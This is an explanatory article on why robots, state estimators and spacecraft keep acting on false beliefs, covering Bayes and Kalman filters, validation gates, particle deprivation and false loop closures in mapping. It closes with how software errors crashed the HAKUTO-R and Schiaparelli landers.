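# Recovering from a persistent false belief in robots and autonomous vehicles

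## What is a persistent false belief in a machine?

Robots, spacecraft and automated cars act on an internal estimate of themselves and the world, such as their position and speed, the kind of object ahead, or whether a door is open. Roboticists call this estimate a belief, however the software stores it and without implying that the machine is conscious. A persistent false belief is a wrong belief that keeps guiding a machine's actions after the machine has received evidence against it.

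In April 2023, the lunar lander HAKUTO-R had a persistent false belief about its altitude. The lander, operated by the Tokyo company ispace, slowed as planned to under one metre per second and estimated that it was on the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the onboard sensors had registered a sharp rise in altitude as the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altitude readings that followed. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then it most likely fell.

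That outcome is odd on its face, because the standard method for keeping a belief up to date corrects mistakes fast.

### How a robot forms a belief

A robot cannot observe the true state of the world directly. The main example in *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005), a widely used textbook, is a robot's position. Every sensor, including GPS, measures position with some error, and in a building where many corridors look alike, a single scan fits several places. An early draft of the book (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2000) lists five sources of uncertainty: unpredictable surroundings, noisy sensors with limited range, motors that wear and slip, simplified models, and computers that must approximate to run in real time. The robot therefore has to infer the state from the commands it has sent to its motors and the readings it has received from its sensors.

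The inference runs in a loop. First the software predicts: it takes the previous belief and works out what the last command should have done to it. A robot that drove forward at one metre per second for one second should be a metre further on, give or take some slippage. Then a sensor reading arrives, and the software updates the prediction, raising the probability of every state that would have made the reading likely and lowering the rest. The robot acts on the result, and the loop starts again. Written out, with x for a possible state, x′ for a possible previous state, u for the command and z for the reading, the two calculations are:

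predicted belief in x = sum over all x′ of P(x | u, x′) × previous belief in x′

new belief in x = η × P(z | x) × predicted belief in x

The factor η only rescales the numbers so that they add up to one. Engineers call the whole procedure a Bayes filter.

Thrun and colleagues give the example of a robot in front of a door. The robot starts with a 50% belief that the door is open. Its camera reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed, so one "open" report raises the belief to 75%. The robot then pushes the door. A push opens a closed door four times in five, so the prediction step raises the belief to 95% before the camera reports again. A second "open" report raises it to 98.3%. The rise from 75% to 95% came from the robot's expectation of its own action, so if the door is locked, the robot is already confident of something false.

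### What it takes to change a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of "open" against "closed" are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, and each reading multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | open) / P(reading | closed)

Suppose a robot believes a door is open with a probability of 99.9% (odds of 999:1), but the door is closed. Its sensor is right 90% of the time. A "closed" reading is then nine times as likely from a closed door as from an open one, so each such reading divides the odds of "open" by nine. After three "closed" readings, the odds have fallen from 999:1 to 111:1, then to about 12:1, then to about 1.4:1, and the robot still favours "open". After a fourth, it gives "closed" a probability of about 87%.

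The sensor's assumed accuracy matters as much as the robot's starting confidence. If the assumed accuracy is only 60%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, and the robot needs 18 "closed" readings before "closed" becomes the more probable state.

| "Closed" readings in a row | Probability of "closed", sensor assumed 90% right | Probability of "closed", sensor assumed 60% right |
|---|---|---|
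| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 17 | over 99.99% | 49.7% |
| 18 | over 99.99% | 60% |

A sensor that reports ten times a second delivers even 18 readings in under two seconds. Greater initial confidence in the false belief doesn't make it last much longer, because the number of readings needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds. At odds of a billion to one, ten readings from the better sensor are enough.

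If the robot gives "closed" a probability of exactly zero, however, no number of readings can raise it, because every update multiplies that zero by something. Such zeros are easy to introduce by accident. Sprague (2022), in *Probabilistic Localization*, works through an example in which a robot may be at any of ten places in a row, with a radio beacon at place 5. The starting belief is spread evenly over places 1 to 5 and gives the others zero probability. When the beacon detector fires, place 4 gets a probability of 26%. Place 6 is equally close to the beacon and explains the signal just as well, but it stays at zero, so a robot actually at place 6 could not learn its position from any number of beacon readings.

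*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rule of the same kind for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model picks each next action. A separate module tracks where household objects may be in a text-based simulated home. When the agent searches a container and does not find the object, the module sets that container's probability to zero and shares the remainder among the places not yet searched. This is reasonable where a search never misses and nobody else moves things. In a real kitchen, a camera can overlook a mug behind a pan, and the module would then leave the right cupboard off the list of possible locations it gives the agent. A chance sighting would reset the belief, but the module would give the agent no reason to look there again.

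The arithmetic also rests on assumptions. Sprague notes that the filter tracks the right probabilities provided that its sensor and motion models are accurate and the current state sums up everything relevant in the past. For instance, the door calculation treats each reading's error as independent of the last. But a pane of glass that causes one false range reading will probably cause another, and a robot that treats ten such readings as independent becomes confident far too quickly. Thrun and colleagues list other violations, including people walking through the scene, errors in the map and approximations made in software, but they add that Bayes filters have proved surprisingly robust to them in practice.

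A machine with working sensors, an adequate model and a sound update method corrects a false belief within a few sensor readings. If the belief lasts for seconds or minutes, something specific has gone wrong.

### Why a belief outlasts the evidence

The door example is enough to show six causes, each of which breaks the update at a different point.

- The robot is too confident. Its starting odds are higher than its evidence warranted, or it underrates its sensor, and each contrary reading then moves the odds too little.
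- Software rejects the reading. A validation gate, a rule that discards any reading too far from the prediction, drops "closed" because the robot expected "open", and the odds stay at 999:1. HAKUTO-R carried a filter of this sort.
- The robot interprets the reading through another false belief. If it takes the sensor to be stuck on "closed", that reading is equally likely whatever the door is doing. The likelihood ratio is 1 and nothing changes.
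- The program discards the history. Should it delete its record after every third reading and start afresh at 999:1, the fourth reading never comes.
- A flag cannot be unset. The software stores "door open" as a yes-or-no value, and no line of code ever switches it back.
- Nobody looks again. One "closed" reading arrives, the odds still stand at 111:1, and the robot turns away to plan a route through the doorway.

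These causes combine. For example, an overconfident estimate makes a gate reject more measurements, because the distance at which the gate rejects them usually depends on how certain the estimate is.

Overconfidence can arise from the computation alone, without any misleading evidence. Many robots use a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of guesses, called particles, often a thousand or so. After each reading, the program redraws the set at random, favouring the guesses that fit. Thrun and colleagues consider a robot that stands still, has no sensors and does not know where it is. Its belief should stay vague indefinitely, but every redraw loses a few guesses by chance and nothing replaces them, until the set consists of copies of a single guess. To an observer, the robot seems to have worked out exactly where it is. If a filter has only one particle, that guess survives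 every redraw, however badly it fits, so measurements have no effect. Using more particles and not redrawing while the robot stands still largely avoids these extreme cases.

Interpretation through another belief is harder to guard against, because it is often right. Sensors do break, and Thrun and colleagues treat "the sensor is broken" as part of the state that a robot may have to estimate. One of their exercises concerns a range sensor that measures up to 3 metres and has a 1% chance of being faulty, in which case it always reports less than 1 metre. True distances are spread evenly over the range. The probability of a fault is 3% after one reading below 1 metre, 45% after four in a row, and 71% after five. Here the robot is right to distrust the sensor. But a run of surprising readings can also occur because the world differs from the robot's picture of it, and a robot that considers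 only a broken sensor will dismiss the readings it needs to correct that picture. ispace's software made this mistake at the crater rim, where the ground really had dropped by about 3 kilometres.

The sixth cause fits the definition only loosely, since a machine can hardly ignore evidence it never collected. It belongs here when the machine gets a first hint and does not follow it up. Sometimes the machine has to act to get the evidence it needs. Thrun and colleagues describe a robot in a symmetrical corridor where two positions produce identical readings. The robot can tell them apart only by driving into one of the rooms, which it may not do for a long time if it drives only where its task requires.

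### Errors of other kinds

A single perception error is much more common than a persistent false belief, and usually harmless. The door sensor in the example is wrong one time in ten. If a robot holds odds of 999:1 that the door is open, one mistaken "closed" reading lowers them to 111:1, and the next correct reading restores them to 999:1. Some resistance to new readings is therefore desirable, because a robot that always believed its latest reading would never be stuck but would be wrong a tenth of the time.

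A persistent false belief differs from acknowledged uncertainty. In a standard robotics test called the kidnapped robot problem, experimenters pick up a robot that knows its position and put it down somewhere else. Thrun and colleagues rank this as harder than starting with no idea of the position. The kidnapped robot must first overcome a confident, wrong belief, while a robot that assigns equal probability to every place can update its estimate from any reading. Real robots are rarely kidnapped, but the test measures whether a robot can recover when its localization fails for other reasons, and no common method guarantees that localization will never fail.

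A machine may also have a correct belief and make a bad decision. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), which covers a method for finding hazards in a design called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, separates the two in a diagram of any controller, human or automatic. In the diagram, a process model, glossed as "beliefs", takes in feedback, and a separate decision-making part uses the model to choose actions. The robot that gave a 98.3% probability to the door being open had drawn the right conclusion from its evidence. If it then drives at the doorway at full speed, it will hit a closed door about one time in sixty, and the fault lies in the decision. The distinction is less clear when a planner receives only the most probable state, because the remaining 1.7% is lost between the two parts and the planner acts as if the door were certainly open.

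### Numbers, labels and text

Safety engineers use "belief" to mean any part of a controller that represents the process it controls, so the term covers machines built in very different ways. Accidents often occur when this representation is wrong, according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation that draws on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

In a filter, the belief is a set of numbers. It may be a probability for every state, as with the door, or a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, as in the Kalman filter that most vehicles use for navigation. Both forms record uncertainty, and weak evidence changes the numbers even when it does not change what the machine does next.

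A label does not accumulate evidence the way a filter does. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes an aircraft's automatic brake controller, which has to determine whether the plane has landed and may infer this from switches that detect weight on the wheels. "Landed" is then a label set to true or false. Three contrary readings in a row bring a filter close to reversing its estimate, but they have no effect on a label unless the programmer has written a rule for counting them.

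A belief is harder to locate in an agent built on a language model. Most of these agents append every action and observation to a growing text, and the model works out the current situation from that text each time. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that observes a knife on the table and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. Both statements are now in the text, and only the model's next step shows which one it is using. To measure the belief more directly, Wang and colleagues add a yes-or-no question to the text, compare the model's scores for the two answers, and subtract the bias the question produces without any history. The resulting number can be right or wrong about the world, and it can fail to change when an observation contradicts it, a failure they call belief inertia. The number is not a calibrated probability,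 and the model does not update it by Bayes' rule. The door calculation is therefore a standard for judging such an agent rather than a description of how it works.

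## Why does a state estimator stop listening to its sensors?

A state estimator stops responding to a working sensor when the uncertainty it calculates for its own estimate is far too small. It then gives each new reading almost no weight or discards it. Both failures occur in the Kalman filter, and similar ones occur in the programs that indoor robots use to locate themselves on a map.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

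The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, runs the same loop of prediction and update as the robot in front of the door, but for quantities that vary continuously. For a vehicle on a straight track, the filter stores an estimate of the position and a variance, P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The square root of P is the standard deviation, in metres. A filter that tracks several quantities at once stores a covariance, a table of their variances and of how their errors vary together.

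With u for the commanded movement and z for the sensor reading, each cycle runs as follows:

predicted estimate = old estimate + u

predicted P = old P + q

innovation = z − predicted estimate

gain K = predicted P / (predicted P + r)

new estimate = predicted estimate + K × innovation

new P = (1 − K) × predicted P

The engineer supplies the variance of the sensor's errors (r) and the process noise (q), which is the uncertainty that each prediction adds. The tutorial *Adding process noise* contrasts a building's height, which needs no process noise because it doesn't change, with the position of an aircraft, which may manoeuvre at any moment.

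Suppose the old estimate is 100 m with a variance of 4 m², the vehicle drives 1 m, and q is 1 m². The prediction is 101 m with a variance of 5 m². If the sensor is typically 5 m off, r is 25 m² and the gain is 5/30, or one sixth. A reading of 107 m gives an innovation of 6 m, so the estimate moves by 1 m, to 102 m, and the variance falls to 4.2 m².

The formulas for the covariance P and the gain K do not include the sensor readings, so the filter computes the same confidence whether all the readings are close to its estimate or far from it. The innovations are much larger when the readings are far from the estimate, but the basic filter does not check their size.

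### Divergence through excess confidence

Suppose an engineer is sure that the vehicle is standing still, sets q to zero and starts the filter with no idea of the position. The gain is then 1 at the first reading, 1/2 at the second and 1/n at the nth, and P falls to r/n after n readings. The estimate is the average of all readings so far, which is the best estimate as long as the vehicle stands still.

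If something moves the vehicle by 10 m after the filter has averaged 100 readings, half of the error remains after another 100, because the average then contains as many old readings as new ones. The error falls to 1 m 900 readings after the move. The table compares this filter with one that has a process noise of 1 m² per step. Both have a sensor variance of 25 m², and the errors are averages that leave out sensor noise.

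| Readings since the jump | Error left, no process noise | Standard deviation this filter reports | Error left, process noise 1 m² per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 0.50 m | 10 m |
| 10 | 9.1 m | 0.48 m | 1.4 m |
| 100 | 5.0 m | 0.35 m | under 1 mm |
| 900 | 1.0 m | 0.16 m | under 1 mm |

At the hundredth reading after the jump, the estimate from the filter without process noise is off by 14 times the standard deviation it reports. The filter with process noise keeps a gain of about 0.18 indefinitely and recovers within seconds. That gain also lets sensor noise jitter its estimate by about 1.6 m, even when the vehicle is parked.

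Engineers call this failure filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of estimation methods, defines it as an estimate drifting so far from the truth that the filter can no longer correct it. According to the review, a frequent cause is repeated underestimation of the error. The estimated error variance shrinks with each update, and eventually the filter may start to ignore observations.

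Increasing the process noise keeps a filter from giving its sensors too little weight, but the right amount is hard to choose. In *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a US Navy report for safety engineers, Cantone and Chirkis (2019) gave 20 readings from a moving vehicle to a filter that assumes the vehicle is stationary. With the process noise, q, set to 0.001, the estimate looked smooth but drifted steadily away from the truth. At 0.01, it followed the vehicle better. At 1, the estimate copied the readings almost exactly, including their noise, so the filter served no purpose.

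Process noise also has to cover whatever the model leaves out. Cantone and Chirkis describe a satellite whose model ignores the extra drag when the atmosphere swells. The innovations grow until the software rejects the measurements, and nothing then corrects the estimated orbit. In the forum thread *Kalman filter error growth*, a user of orbit-calculation software describes an estimate that went wrong after about 50 hours, although the simulated measurements had ideal noise. A respondent suspected that the gain had become too small to correct the estimate.

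The motion and sensors of most real vehicles follow curved relationships, which common versions of the filter approximate, for instance with straight lines. This also makes the filter overconfident, because P does not include the approximation errors. According to *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024), the problem gets worse with more accurate sensors, because these errors then make up a larger share of the total error. The paper adds that no general method yet prevents this overconfidence while also improving the estimate.

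### The validation gate

A diverging filter still uses every reading, however little weight it gives them. Many systems also have a validation gate, which decides whether a reading reaches the filter at all. The gate compares the squared innovation with the variance that the filter predicts for it:

accept the reading if innovation² / (predicted P + r) ≤ threshold

For a single measurement, a threshold of 9 accepts any reading within three standard deviations of the predicted value. If the filter's assumptions hold, this "three-sigma" gate rejects 0.27% of good readings. For two measurements at once, Cantone and Chirkis give an equivalent threshold of about 12.

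Engineers add a gate because sensors produce wild readings. Without one, a single reading 3,000 m off would move the estimate by more than 500 m in the filter with a gain of 0.18. In a small test, Cantone and Chirkis gave a filter ten readings between 0.2 and 1.5 feet, then one of 10 feet to imitate a failed sensor. The three-sigma gate accepted the first ten and rejected the last, so the false reading did not move the estimate.

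The gating test cannot distinguish a bad reading from a bad prediction, since both produce a large innovation. Cantone and Chirkis warn that a gate may reject valid measurements during sharp manoeuvres, when the model's predictions are least accurate and the vehicle most needs correction. They recommend a wide gate, of five standard deviations or more, because failed sensors tend to produce very large errors.

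### How a gate locks out a working sensor

When the gate rejects a reading, the filter skips the update. P then grows by q at every step, and the gate slowly widens. Whether it widens soon enough depends on the size of the error.

Take a process noise of 1 m² per step, a sensor variance of 25 m² and a three-sigma gate. In normal operation the predicted variance of the innovation settles at about 30.5 m², so the gate accepts readings within 16.6 m of the prediction. Now let the true value change by 3,000 m, roughly the change in altitude that HAKUTO-R's software rejected at the crater rim. The gate will accept a correct reading only when

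3,000² / (predicted P + r) ≤ 9

which requires a variance of 1,000,000 m². At 1 m² per step, that takes about a million steps, or 28 hours at ten readings a second. The sensor works perfectly throughout. Without the gate, the same filter would have brought the error below 1 m in about four seconds.

| Discrepancy | Correct readings rejected before the gate reopens | Time at 10 readings a second | Readings needed with no gate to get within 1 m |
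|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 14 | 1.4 seconds | about 15 |
| 100 m | 1,081 | 1.8 minutes | about 23 |
| 1,000 m | about 111,000 | 3.1 hours | about 35 |
| 3,000 m | about 1,000,000 | 28 hours | about 40 |

The lockout time grows with the square of the discrepancy, so the largest errors go uncorrected for longest. If the estimate keeps drifting away from the truth, the gate may never reopen. A drift of one millimetre per step, for example, makes the discrepancy grow in proportion to time, but the gate widens only with the square root of time, so the discrepancy stays outside it.

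These numbers are illustrative, not the settings of any lander. A filter that also estimates velocity reopens its gate much sooner, because a small uncertainty in speed becomes a large uncertainty in position. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (Walsh, 2025) gives the standard model, in which random accelerations of strength q add q × t³/3 to the variance of the position after t seconds without an update. If q is 1 m²/s³, the gate accepts a 3,000 m discrepancy after about 144 seconds. If q is a hundredth of that, it takes 11 minutes, which is still too long for a vehicle about to land.

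### What simulations of gated filters show

A gate can do harm even when the sensor and the model are both sound. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports 1,200 simulated runs of 120 steps in which a filter tracked one object. The noise was exactly what the filter assumed and there were no spurious readings, so every rejection was a mistake. The typical position error was 3.28 without a gate and 5.44 with a gate set to accept 95% of readings.

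Losing one reading in twenty should do little harm, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the difference. The uncertainty of the average was ±0.02 without the gate and ±1.14 with it, which also implies that a few runs had enormous errors. The gate accepted 93.6% of readings instead of the intended 95%. Both results are what one would expect if, in a few runs, the gate got stuck rejecting nearly every reading.

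Or's main finding is that a gate can distort the tuning of a filter's assumed sensor noise. Engineers often set this noise from the size of past innovations, but a gate lets only the smaller ones through, so the sensor appears more accurate than it is. For a two-dimensional measurement and a 95% gate, the average normalised squared innovation falls from 2 to 1.685. In Or's simulation, a tuning rule designed to restore the average to 2 lowered the assumed noise variance to 80% of the true value. That narrowed the gate, and the share of accepted readings fell to 91%. Correcting for the gate's effect brought the assumed noise back to within about 4% of the truth. The effect on position error is less clear, because the uncertainties of the gated versions overlap.

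A small experiment by Cantone and Chirkis shows how early readings can determine which later ones a filter accepts. They set a gate at one standard deviation, which is much too narrow, and gave the filter ten noisy readings of a vehicle standing at 1.0 feet. The first two readings happened to be low, at 0.6 and 0.2 feet. The filter accepted them, rejected the next five and then accepted only two more, which were also low. All ten readings average 0.96 feet, but the four it accepted average 0.45 feet.

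Filters that handle outliers more gradually can also lose track of the true state. Walsh compared four of them in 1,000 simulated runs, each with 600 readings of an object moving at nearly constant velocity. Walsh counted a track as lost if its error, after the first quarter of the run, exceeded an ordinary Kalman filter's largest error in any run. With ordinary bell-curve noise, none of the four lost a track. With noise that often produced extreme values, three of them lost 28, 36 and 41 tracks, and all three reported too little uncertainty.

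Much of the trouble began when each filter computed its first position and velocity from just two readings. If one was an outlier, the filter started with a confident but wrong estimate, and later correct readings probably looked like outliers. The fourth filter, Walsh's own, had the same bad starts but recovered every time. It had an advantage because the simulated noise in the test matched its noise model, but it also lost no tracks under the other two kinds of noise.

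### When no particle is near the truth

A particle filter has no gain and often no gate, but it can also become unable to use correct readings. Each reading changes only the weights of the guesses already in the filter's set. If none of those guesses is near the true position, a condition called particle deprivation, they all fit the reading badly. The software then rescales the weights to add up to one, which makes the least bad guess look probable.

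A state estimator stops responding to its sensors as a result of normal operation. As a robot using a particle filter becomes sure of its position, guesses elsewhere on the map get low weights and, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, disappear when the program draws a new set of guesses. This saves computing time as long as the robot is right. If someone then carries the robot to another room, as in the kidnapped robot problem, there may be no guesses left in that room for the new sensor readings to support. In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) conclude that the basic particle filter is unfit for this problem.

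A more accurate sensor can make the estimate worse. In one simulation, a robot drove in a circle and used a camera to locate an object, with 1,000 particles, each a guess at the object's position. The error was smallest when the sensor noise was between 10% and 20%, and it rose again as the noise fell towards 1%. When the sensor is very accurate, the filter gives almost no weight to a guess that is half a metre off, so only nearly perfect guesses survive. In one failed run, no particle was close enough when the camera first saw the object. The filter gradually removed every guess except those at the centre of the circle, which survived because the camera never pointed there and no reading could test them. The final estimate was 394 cm from the object's true position.

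In tests on a real robot, a standard program often failed after a kidnapping. Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), in *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, put a small wheeled robot down at ten locations in each of three places: a laboratory of about 20 m², an apartment of 70 m² and a building floor of 600 m². People stood nearby, and the experimenters moved some furniture where they could. The robot ran nav2-amcl, a widely used particle filter. It settled on a position in seven of ten trials in the laboratory, two of ten in the apartment and none on the building floor. When it succeeded, it took about a minute on average.

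The experimenters had the program search the whole map as soon as the robot touched the ground, so it did not have to detect the kidnapping. Most trials failed anyway. Their own method, which searches the map afresh at every step, settled in all 30 trials, in under 16 seconds on average in each place. Ten trials per place is a small sample, but the difference between the two methods is large.

In *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments Using Only Four Onboard* (2026), a simulated drone jumped to another location for ten seconds. A plain particle filter needed 16.9 seconds from the start of the jump to recover, so its estimate was still wrong when the displacement ended. A version that adds random particles when the sensor readings stop fitting its estimate needed 2.9 seconds.

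### Look-alike places and bent maps

The failures described so far begin when the estimator ignores correct readings. A mapping robot can also form a persistent false belief by accepting a reading that matches the wrong place. This happens when two places produce such similar readings that the software treats them as one, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing.

Mistaking one place for another does the most damage when the robot is building its map as it goes, which is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. The program stores a chain of past positions, each linked to the next by the distance that the wheels or cameras measured. Small errors add up along the chain. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, the program adds a link between the two visits, called a loop closure, and adjusts all the positions at once so that the links agree as well as possible.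 This removes much of the accumulated error if the recognition is correct, but a false loop closure forces two separate places together on the map.

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor in ten steps of 1 m and mistakes the door at the far end for an identical door at the start. If the program gives this match the same weight as each measured step, it spreads the 10 m contradiction evenly over eleven links, which are the ten steps and the match. Each step shrinks by 0.91 m, and the corridor comes out 0.9 m long, which is easy to spot. After a drive of 1,000 steps, however, a match that is wrong by 10 m changes each step by only a centimetre, which looks like ordinary wheel slip. The robot then uses the distorted map to interpret later readings.

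Repetitive structures cause many false loop closures, in which a mapping program mistakes one place for another. *Efficiently Closing Loops in LiDAR-Based SLAM Using Point Cloud Density Maps* (2025) shows a bridge whose identical arches led a program to match two different stretches of it. *HuMemSLAM* (2026) reports tests in a multi-level garage whose levels look much alike. ORB-SLAM3, a popular visual mapping program, accepted ten false closures there, and about 92% of its closures were correct. The paper's own method accepted one false closure, and 99% of its closures were correct. ORB-SLAM3 found 43 more closures, but its path was less accurate, with an error of 3.6 m against 3.0 m. That difference is modest, so a few false closures among many correct ones need not ruin a map.

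Stricter matching does not reliably keep false closures out. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) tested robots on flat terrain with few landmarks, chosen to resemble another planet. Some matches with more than 300 agreeing points were still wrong, and raising the required number of points mainly removed correct closures. Programs can also check whether each new closure is consistent with the others. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) tested such a check with up to half of all closures false. It succeeded in over 90% of cases on flat maps and 83% in three dimensions.

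### Estimators that learn from data

Researchers have begun to replace parts of the Kalman filter with neural networks, partly because q and r are hard to set by hand. Learning can make the estimate more accurate without improving its stated uncertainty. KalmanNet, an early design, uses a network to compute the gain and outputs no covariance. The standard gate needs a predicted variance to compare with the innovation, so it cannot work with such an estimator. Software that uses the estimate also has no measure of how far to rely on it.

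Newer designs restore the covariance and train it. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) trains its network with a formula that heavily penalises estimates that are both wrong and confident. The resulting filter beat the conventional Kalman filter and an earlier learned one when the sensor noise did not follow a bell curve. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) compared several filters on four problems in which part of the physics was missing from the model. A conventional filter with fixed noise settings was overconfident in all four. Unscented KalmanNet had the lowest error in each and the most reliable covariance of the filters that report one. However, its training checks the uncertainty of each quantity separately, not the correlations between them.

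The network may also replace the equations of motion. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025) calculates how uncertainty passes through such a network and reports better-calibrated estimates than existing methods, including on a standard chaotic test problem. In all of these designs, the network learns its calibration from examples, so even a network that is well calibrated on those examples may be poorly calibrated after a kind of event they did not include.

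When a robot is suddenly moved, an ordinary filter can make an accurate neural network's position estimates worse. *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) describes a network that estimates a robot's position from radio signals, followed by a Kalman filter that smooths the estimates. In a simulator, the experimenters "kidnapped" the robot, meaning they abruptly moved it to a new position. With 64 antennas, the network's estimates were accurate, but adding the filter made them worse, probably because it kept averaging good estimates of the new position with predictions that started from the old one.

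## How did two landers crash with working altimeters?

HAKUTO-R and Schiaparelli, a European test lander, both had altimeters that measured the distance to the ground correctly, but both acted as if they were several kilometres lower than they were. HAKUTO-R's software discarded the correct readings over the Moon in April 2023. Schiaparelli's software used its altimeter's readings over Mars in October 2016, but combined them with a badly wrong estimate of which way the lander was pointing.

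### HAKUTO-R rejects its rangefinder

HAKUTO-R had two ways to estimate its altitude. One was an inertial measurement unit, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to sense rotation and acceleration, from which software can calculate how the vehicle has moved. The other was a laser rangefinder pointed at the ground. According to the trade publication SpaceNews, the two altitudes had converged before the lander reached the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land.

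An inertial unit cannot sense the ground, so only the rangefinder registered the drop at the crater rim. The software attributed the disagreement between the two sensors to a rangefinder fault and kept using an altitude estimate that left out the crater's depth. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had chosen this rule "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure".

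ispace has not explained whether the software tested each later reading and rejected it, or ruled the sensor out for good. The space writer Jatan Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, presumes that it had written the rangefinder off. The result could have been the same either way, since a discrepancy of 3,000 m can keep even an ordinary validation gate closed for minutes or hours.

The lander began its descent from about 100 km, and its estimated altitude reached zero 63 minutes later, around the scheduled landing time. It was actually about 5 km up and descending at less than 1 m/s. At that speed it needed at least another 83 minutes of thrust to reach the ground, and it did not have enough fuel. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 m/s, which is consistent with the impact speed of more than 100 m/s that SpaceNews reported.

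The cliff accounts for only about 3 of the 5 km. The rest may have come from drift in the inertial estimate, which went uncorrected after the software began ignoring the rangefinder, or from ground that kept sloping down beyond the rim.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. Amateur radio observers tracking the lander's signal independently concluded that it ended in free fall, and NASA photographed at least four large pieces of debris. Mehta puts the wreck about 6.7 km from the target, so the lander had navigated fairly well horizontally. But the explanation of what the software did comes from ispace's own analysis of its flight data.

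### A crater that the simulations left out

The rejection rule made more sense for ispace's original landing site, Lacus Somniorum. On that lava plain with few craters, a sudden 3 km jump in the readings would more likely mean a broken rangefinder than a cliff. ispace moved the site to Atlas Crater after the mission's February 2021 critical design review, the last major check of a design before construction. Ujiie said the company made the change "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and its customers.

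Mehta reports from ispace's briefing that the company chose the final site only a month before its December 2022 launch, but *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, a Space.com article, puts the change several months before launch. ispace had simulated many landings using real terrain data, but it had tested landings on the plain most extensively. The company concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the ground along the new route.

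The American company Draper developed the landing software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on behalf of ispace because the fault came from requirements ispace had set.

### Schiaparelli misreads its radar

Schiaparelli was meant to show that the European Space Agency (ESA) could land on Mars. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes the descent second by second, using data the lander transmitted on the way down. Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's inspector general, chaired the eleven-member inquiry board, which included an engineer from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

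| Time (UTC) | Actual situation | What the software estimated | What the lander did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute opened and the lander swung faster than its gyroscope could measure | A steady turn in one direction | Continued its descent |
| 14:46:19 | The lander hung almost upright and its radar began to return correct ranges | Nearly upside down and below ground | Compared the radar with the inertial estimate |
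| 14:46:46 | The radar still worked | Still below ground | Accepted the radar after a failed check and began the final descent phase |
| 14:46:49 | Several kilometres up | Low enough to drop the parachute | Dropped the parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | Falling | Below ground | Fired its thrusters |
| 14:46:54 | About 3.7 km up | Almost no energy left to brake away | Shut the thrusters off |
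| 14:47:28 | Hit the ground at about 150 m/s | Already landed | Had switched to its surface programme during the fall |

The false belief began with the gyroscope. Shortly after the parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than the gyroscope could measure, and the inertial unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning at exactly the maximum measurable rate, and added that rotation to its estimate of the lander's attitude, the direction it was pointing. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so its true rotation largely cancelled out.

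The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up far longer. At 150 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds adds about 2 degrees of error, while a little over a second adds 165 degrees, which was about the final error. The swinging soon died down, but the software's attitude estimate stayed wrong because a gyroscope measures only changes in direction.

The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam. To turn such a range into an altitude, the software has to multiply it by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical:

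altitude = range × cos(angle from vertical)

For a lander hanging straight down, the angle is zero, the cosine is 1 and the altitude equals the range. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a range of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km. (The real radar had four antennas pointing in slightly different directions, but the error worked the same way.)

The software detected a conflict between the radar and the inertial unit when their measurements of changes in speed and altitude disagreed for more than five seconds. Because the lander could not land without its radar, the designers had programmed the software to use the radar anyway in this case, and it did. The program had no check on its estimate of the lander's attitude.

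Each later step followed correctly from the negative altitude. The lander could drop its parachute only if its altitude was below a set limit, and could stop its thrusters only if its total energy, from height and speed together, was below another limit. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram, and the lander would have needed a speed of more than 160 m/s to cancel that out. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as their control logic allowed, after 3 seconds. They should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017).

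### Opposite responses to the same conflict

Both landers' software detected that the altimeter disagreed with the estimate. HAKUTO-R's software discarded the altimeter readings and kept the estimate, while Schiaparelli's kept the readings but interpreted them using the part of the estimate that was wrong.

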